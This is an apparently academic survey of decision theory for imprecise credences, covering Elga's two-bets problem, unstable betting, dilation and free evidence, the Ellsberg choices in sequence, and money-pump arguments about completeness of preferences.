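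In the two-bets problem, she has only two options at a time. Chandler supposes that she thinks she has an even chance of accepting B, whatever she does about A, and shows that E-admissibility then permits her to refuse both bets. If her credence is [0.1, 0.8], accepting A is worth $0 on the function at 0.8, and refusing it is worth $5. Refusing A is therefore best on that function, and refusing B afterwards is best on another.

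### Can she predict her own bets?

The maximin reply requires the agent to know what she will do about B. According to Mahtani, agents with imprecise credences usually don't know this. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on some New Year's Day years from now. Most people would gladly buy it for one cent and turn it down at 99 cents, but at 45 cents they waver. If pressed, they will decide, perhaps by tossing a coin or going by their mood, but they could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and preferences.

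Mahtani calls such betting behaviour unstable and considers it typical of imprecise credences. If the ticket pays out when a fair coin lands heads, an agent's behaviour is unstable only at a price of exactly 50 cents. If her credence that the ticket will pay out is [0.1, 0.8], her behaviour is unstable at any price from 10 to 80 cents. She is like someone who has glimpsed a jar of sweets and must say whether it holds at least 150.

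Now suppose she has refused A. Accepting B means staking $10 to get back $25 if H is true, which is like paying 40 cents for a $1 ticket. That price is well inside her unstable range, so she will decide on a whim. If she has accepted A, taking B changes her winnings by the same amounts, and Mahtani expects her to be just as unstable. Without something like a brain scanner, neither she nor an observer who knows her evidence and preferences can tell what she will do. So she can't treat accepting A as choosing both bets, or refusing it as choosing neither, and the maximin reply fails.

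Mahtani accepts that a sensible person wouldn't refuse both bets. But a theory of imprecise credences has to explain this, so its defenders can't just assume it to show that the agent's behaviour in this case is predictable. It also doesn't help them to say that maximin is only an idealised model, or that an agent's credences are too vague for the rule to yield a definite choice. Either may be true, but then the agent can't rely on the rule to predict her answer to B.

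Mahtani turns this into a harder version of Elga's challenge. A good rule must allow unstable betting wherever credences are imprecise, but still make it irrational to refuse both bets. Maximin with foresight doesn't allow the unstable betting, and permissive rules don't forbid refusing both bets. The narrowing proposal, on which choices narrow the agent's credence, is also unsatisfactory. Suppose someone buys two $1 tickets, for 50 and 51 cents, and the wind blows the betting slips away. Five minutes later the bookmaker offers her the same tickets again. Mahtani thinks she could reasonably refuse both, but on the narrowing proposal her earlier purchases have raised all her credences to at least 0.51, so she would have to buy the 50-cent ticket. Only the planning and sequence proposals might meet the harder challenge, by applying to some series of choices and not others, and they still face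 the Sally argument.

Elga's own view also faces a problem. If an agent with sharp credences can still bet unstably, then sharp credences don't explain why a rational agent wouldn't refuse both bets. If sharp credences guarantee stable betting, then Elga's view makes nearly everyone irrational, because nearly everyone wavers over some range of prices. Elga could reply that people merely fall short of an ideal. But Mahtani thinks that refusing both bets is stupid in the everyday sense, and an ideal that ordinary people don't meet can't explain why they wouldn't refuse both.

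This is convincing as a description of how people bet, but it is less damaging to maximin as a rule about how they should bet. Mahtani asks why anyone would think that an agent lacks sharp credences if her betting were perfectly stable. One answer is that there can be a stable gap between her buying and selling prices. The maximin chooser, for example, always buys the $100 ticket at $10 or less and sells it at $80 or more. In a later paper, *The Dispositional Account of Credence*, Mahtani notes that many other theories identify imprecise credence with such a gap. On those theories an imprecise agent can be quite predictable. But a defender of maximin who makes it a requirement of rationality must also call ordinary wavering irrational, which is the result that Mahtani finds so unattractive in Elga's view.

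The objection doesn't apply to Bradley and Steele's permissive defence. Mahtani says in a note that the maximin reply is not their ultimate objection to Elga, and the rules they defend don't require the agent to forecast anything. Those rules leave her answer to B open, as they should if whims decide it. They fail the other half of Mahtani's challenge because they permit her to refuse both bets, but that half restates the premise that Bradley and Steele reject.

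Instability even helps them, because an agent who will answer B on a whim can't foresee that refusing A will leave her with nothing.

But foresight can count against her even if she isn't certain of her later choices. Suppose she knows that she would take B after accepting A, as most people surely would. Accepting A is then worth a sure $5 on every function in her representor. Refusing A is worth most on the function that gives H 0.8, where its value is $10 multiplied by the chance that she then accepts B. If she thinks that chance is below one half, refusing A is worth less than $5 on every function, and even the non-dominated-set rule forbids it. So the permissive defence covers an agent who can't say what she would do, or who would probably take B after refusing A, but not one who knows she would take B after accepting A and suspects she would refuse it after refusing A.

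## What can coherence arguments still show about rational agents?

A coherence argument infers that an agent must have certain beliefs or preferences because her choices could otherwise form a dominated sequence. Elga argues this way when he concludes that credences must be sharp because an imprecise agent might forgo $5. How much such an argument shows depends on what "could" means. The agent's choice rule might require a dominated sequence or only permit one. One can also ask whether she ever follows such a sequence, whatever her rule permits.

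### Requiring, permitting and doing

A decision rule is bad if it requires a dominated sequence of choices, as maximin does when an agent applies it to each of Elga's bets separately. But this alone doesn't give the agent a reason to abandon her imprecise credences, because she can follow maximin with foresight instead. Showing that the credences are at fault would require showing that every reasonable rule for agents with imprecise credences has a flaw of this kind.

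Elga thinks that an acceptable decision rule must not even permit an agent to refuse both bets. If an agent's rule fails this test, calling her irrational requires the further premise that rationality must rule out every dominated sequence of choices, which Bradley and Steele reject. Passing the test doesn't prove that her credences are sharp either, because maximin with foresight also passes.

An agent may also have a permissive rule and happen never to follow a dominated sequence of choices. Someone who takes both bets may have a sharp credence of 0.5, or a credence of [0.1, 0.8] and a permissive rule, and the bookmaker can't tell which. If an agent never follows a dominated sequence, we can conclude at most that an agent with sharp credences could have made the same choices.

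Dominated sequences may also reveal less about imprecise agents than about sharp ones. Sud (2014), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, reports an argument for this by Jonathan Weisberg. A sharp agent's credences settle which bets she regards as fair, so if those bets together guarantee a loss, her opinions conflict. An imprecise agent often has no opinion on whether a bet is fair, so she can turn down two bets that together would have earned her $5 without contradicting herself.

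### Paying to avoid free evidence

A decision rule that passes Elga's test can do badly on other tests. Bradley and Steele's 2016 paper starts from I. J. Good's theorem that a sharp agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. The evidence lets her pick the best option for each thing she might learn, instead of one option for every case. Evidence is free in Good's sense if learning it changes neither her options nor the value of their outcomes. If a friend tells you who killed Mr Ratchett before you read *Murder on the Orient Express*, that evidence isn't free, because it makes the book less fun.

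Suppose urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 units of utility or loses 1, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the agent can find out which urn was chosen, she will bet only when it is X, and her expected utility rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

Now suppose she knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black and ten white. Her credence in black is still exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn is matched by an equal shortage in the other. But when she learns which urn the coin picked, her credence in black spreads to [0, 1], whichever urn it is. Philosophers call this dilation. The expected value of the bet now ranges from −1 to 3.

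After seeing the evidence, a maximin chooser would refuse the bet and get 0. Without the evidence, she would take it and expect to gain 1. Because she can foresee this, her rule requires her to pay any fee below 1 to avoid the evidence, whereas the same foresight won her $5 from Elga's bookmaker.

The non-dominated-set rule is less strict. Under it, the agent may bet or not once she knows the urn. For the committee member who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, learning is worth 1.5 if the committee then bets only on X, 1 if it bets on either urn, 0 if it never bets and −0.5 if it bets only on Y. Staying ignorant for a small fee is worth slightly less than 1, which is within this range, so this member can't call either option better. The rule therefore permits the agent either to pay to stay ignorant or to learn.

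Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits an agent to look at free evidence. By Good's theorem, each committee member would expect to do at least as well with the evidence as without it if the later choice were hers alone. The committee may make the choice she would make, so her set of values for learning always includes one at least as high as the value of not learning. Bradley and Steele conclude that avoiding free evidence may sometimes be permissible but should never be the only permissible option.

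The proof treats the later choice as open, and its result is less secure if the agent can attach a probability to that choice. Suppose she bets on a whim, like the people Mahtani describes, and thinks she is as likely to bet as not, whichever urn the coin picks. Learning is then worth 0.5 on every function in her representor, while staying ignorant is worth 1. Even the non-dominated-set rule would now require her to pay a fee of, say, 0.4 to avoid learning. She could resolve to bet regardless of what she learns, but that would only bring the value of learning back to 1.

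### Independence and completeness

Bradley and Steele trace the difference between the two rules to two axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. Independence requires that she prefers A to B if and only if she also prefers a lottery that gives her A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same lottery with B in place of A.

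Maximin satisfies completeness because it gives every option a single score, its lowest expected utility. But it violates independence, as the example of the two urns shows. If the agent doesn't know what is in X, she prefers not betting, which is worth 0, to a bet on black from X, which could be worth as little as −1. Her preference reverses when a fair coin decides whether she gets one of these options or a bet on black from Y. If heads gives her no bet and tails gives her the bet on Y, the lowest expected value is −0.5. If heads gives her the bet on X instead, the expected value is exactly 1, because her uncertainty about one urn offsets her uncertainty about the other.

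Bradley and Steele take from Seidenfeld an argument that a reversal like this can force an agent to pay to stay ignorant. Suppose she prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. She can wait to learn whether the result is C and, if it isn't, choose between A and B. Or she can pay a small fee to choose between the lotteries beforehand. If she waits, she will choose A over B, so waiting amounts to taking the lottery she likes less. She must therefore pay the fee if it is small enough.

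Under the non-dominated-set rule, by contrast, the preferences on which all the functions agree satisfy independence, because each function ranks the two lotteries as it ranks A and B. These preferences violate completeness, because the functions disagree about many pairs of options. Bradley and Steele conclude more generally that giving up independence can make such losses mandatory, while giving up completeness makes them only permissible. They apply the claim about independence to every violation of it, but their argument covers only outright reversals.

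Bradley and Steele would rather give up completeness. Bradley gives a further reason in his 2019 paper, where he complains that maximin is "too precise". Imprecise credences were appealing partly because they let an agent suspend judgement between two options, but maximin always ranks the options.

### Three rules that forbid refusing both bets

Sud, Moss and Rinard try to keep the agent's credences imprecise without permitting her to refuse both bets.

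Sud calls a sequence of choices admissible if at least one function in the representor ranks it at least as high as every other sequence. His rule forbids a step that could lead, through later permissible choices, to an inadmissible sequence when some other step carries no such risk. Refusing A is risky because the agent may go on to refuse B. Accepting A is safe, so she must accept it, and she may then accept or refuse B. Since the rule doesn't depend on her past choices, it isn't vulnerable to the Sally argument. It also leaves B optional when B is the only bet on offer.

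But under the rule, what a person may choose now can depend on who will choose later. Sud imagines that Annie decides about A and her twin Anjali decides about B, but Annie gets all the winnings and bears all the losses. The twins have the same credences, and both care only about Annie's money. Annie may now refuse A, although the money at stake is the same as before. Sud replies that our judgements of rationality do seem to depend on whether one person makes all the choices.

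He proves that an agent who follows his rule always ends up with an admissible sequence if she chooses between two bets at a time and all the bets are on one proposition. If she chooses among three at a time, she may not. In his example, a game-show contestant with a credence of [0, 1] in some proposition picks one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. The table gives her total winnings if the proposition is true, then if it is false.

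| First choice | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 / $1 | $5 / $9 | $11 / $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 / $6 | $1 / $14 | $7 / $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 / $3 | $4 / $11 | $10 / $9 |

Each of the last three doors is best on some credence function in the contestant's set, so the contestant may pick any of them at the second stage. Whichever door the contestant picks first, they may therefore end up with a pair of doors that is worse than another available pair, whether the proposition is true or false. Door 1 followed by Door 5 and Door 3 followed by Door 5 are both worse than Door 2 followed by Door 6, and Door 2 followed by Door 4 is worse than Door 1 followed by Door 6. Sud concludes that a case like this can repair Elga's argument. The repaired argument still does not count against maximin with foresight, under which the contestant picks Door 3 and then Door 6.

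Moss's theory also handles the game show. On her view, an agent whose committee is split identifies with one member and maximises expected value by that member's credences. She may later identify with another member, but this happens rarely and never as a strategy. No member would refuse both of Elga's bets, so the agent takes at least one unless she happens to switch in the short time between the offers.

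Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats a representor as some philosophers treat vague words such as "tall", with each credence function as one way of making the agent's beliefs precise. An action is determinately permissible if every function permits it, determinately impermissible if none does, and indeterminate in its permissibility if only some do. Only some functions permit refusing A, and only some permit refusing B, so it is indeterminate whether each refusal is permissible. But no function permits refusing both, so the double refusal is determinately impermissible. This is the verdict Elga wants on the pair, though the theory gives the agent little guidance while she is deciding about either bet.

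### The Ellsberg choices in sequence

Under all three rules, the agent looks for a single function that supports the whole sequence. Bradley argues that this is why the rules fail with Ellsberg's urn of thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones. In his version, someone draws a marble, puts it back and draws again. The agent bets on red or on blue for the first draw, and on "not blue" or on "not red" for the second. She makes both choices before she learns either result, and each winning bet pays 1. Her expected winnings depend on b, the probability of blue, which ranges from 0 to 2/3 across her representor.

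| Her two bets | Expected winnings | If b = 0 | If b = 1/3 | If b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then "not red" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, then "not blue" | 4/3 − b | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Blue, then "not red" | 2/3 + b | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Blue, then "not blue" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People who dislike unknown odds choose red and then "not red". If a credence function gives blue a probability below 1/3, the best choices are red and "not blue". If the probability is above 1/3, the best choices are blue and "not red". The Ellsberg pair is among the best only at exactly 1/3, where all four pairs are equally good. So no function supports a strict preference for both of the bets with known odds. Moss's agent could have such preferences only by switching functions between the choices, and for the preferences to be stable she would have to switch systematically, which Moss rules out.

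To test whether the function at 1/3 could at least justify the choices, Bradley adds a third choice, between red and a blue bet with a slightly higher prize. Someone who really dislikes unknown odds will still pick red, but the function at 1/3 now gives the blue bet the higher expected value.

The conflict extends beyond these three rules. Suppose the agent gets a small bonus for choosing blue, whatever marble comes out. Blue and "not blue" are then together worth 1 plus the bonus on every credence function, while red and "not red" are still worth 1. If she still prefers known odds despite the bonus, she passes up a pair of bets that is worth more on every function in her set, just as she does when she refuses both of Elga's bets. A rule that forbids every such sequence of choices must also forbid her Ellsberg choices.

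Bradley thinks maximin with foresight passes both tests, because it solves Elga's problem and requires the Ellsberg choices. That is right if the agent judges each choice on its own. If she adds up her winnings, as she did with Elga's bets, then blue and "not blue" together are also worth exactly 1 to her, so she may choose either pair. With the bonus, she must choose blue. Permissive rules that judge each choice separately allow the Ellsberg choices, even with the bonus, for the same reason they allow her to refuse both of Elga's bets. They don't explain why she would prefer known odds, but Bradley asks only that a theory permit the choices.

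A defender of the three rules could deny that a theory has to allow the Ellsberg choices. Bradley admits he has no decisive answer, and notes that experiments on how people choose in such cases have had mixed results. But the Ellsberg choices are one of the usual motivations for imprecise credences, and the reasons for calling these choices irrational are often reasons to reject imprecise credences altogether.

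The defender might do better to reply that Elga's bets depend on one event, while Bradley's depend on two separate draws. Bradley himself finds the Ellsberg choices more clearly rational with two draws. The bonus supports this reply, because with a single draw it would be a sure gain, as in Elga's case, but with two it only raises the agent's expected winnings. Bradley leaves the idea for others to develop. To meet both Elga's challenge and Bradley's, Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluationist approach that Rinard uses.

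None of this helps Elga directly, because sharp agents who maximise expected utility can't have the Ellsberg preferences either. So if a theory must allow those preferences, sharp credences fail too.

### Money pumps for complete preferences

Elga's defenders could instead argue directly that rational preferences must be complete. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson says there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. These axioms entail expected utility theory when combined with continuity, for which he finds only something close to a money pump.

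The simplest money-pump argument for completeness relies on a missing preference. Suppose a student can't rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. She has a place at law school with a small grant. She can swap it for a place at a conservatoire, and then swap that for the law place without the grant. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up worse off than she began. But she may also keep her first place, or make one swap and stop. She could also adopt a policy of never accepting anything worse than what she has already given up. Elga's Sally argument gives her a reason to doubt that rationality requires this policy, but she can still follow it.

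Gustafsson uses a principle of precaution to try to show that incomplete preferences can require a loss, not just permit one. Roughly, an agent should stay out of a situation in which she could permissibly make herself worse off if she has nothing to gain by entering it. The principle addresses Bradley and Steele's distinction between permission and requirement, but it is hard to accept when the later choice is entirely up to the agent, since she can enter the situation and then not make herself worse off. Precaution makes sense for someone who doubts that she will choose well later, but it is less clear why anyone else needs it. Sud's ban on risky steps rests on a similar thought, and he presents it as a weak requirement that only breaks ties between admissible plans.

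Other coherence arguments also depend on whether completeness holds. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He thinks it works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate. So it matters whether the law student lacks a preference or has one that is indeterminate. The 2026 money pump by Elga and Gustafsson assumes completeness, so it doesn't settle this question.

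*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that money-pump arguments rely on substantive assumptions that may well be false. It also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. An argument that assumes an agent knows every offer in advance might support the first claim but still be a poor guide to how advanced artificial agents will behave.

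In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024, latest version April 2025), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears give a different kind of argument, which doesn't involve sequences of choices. It relies on two principles about which lotteries are better. The first principle is that a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They argue that, with modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in moral and prudential value.

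The argument doesn't involve permitted or required losses, so Bradley and Steele's distinction between them doesn't answer it. If the argument succeeds, it could undermine their comparison with goods that nobody can rank, such as the town council's homes and trees. But the agent in the two-bets problem can rank the outcomes, because they are all sums of money. Her preferences are incomplete only because she doesn't know how likely H is, so an argument that the values of outcomes must be comparable doesn't show that her credence must be sharp.
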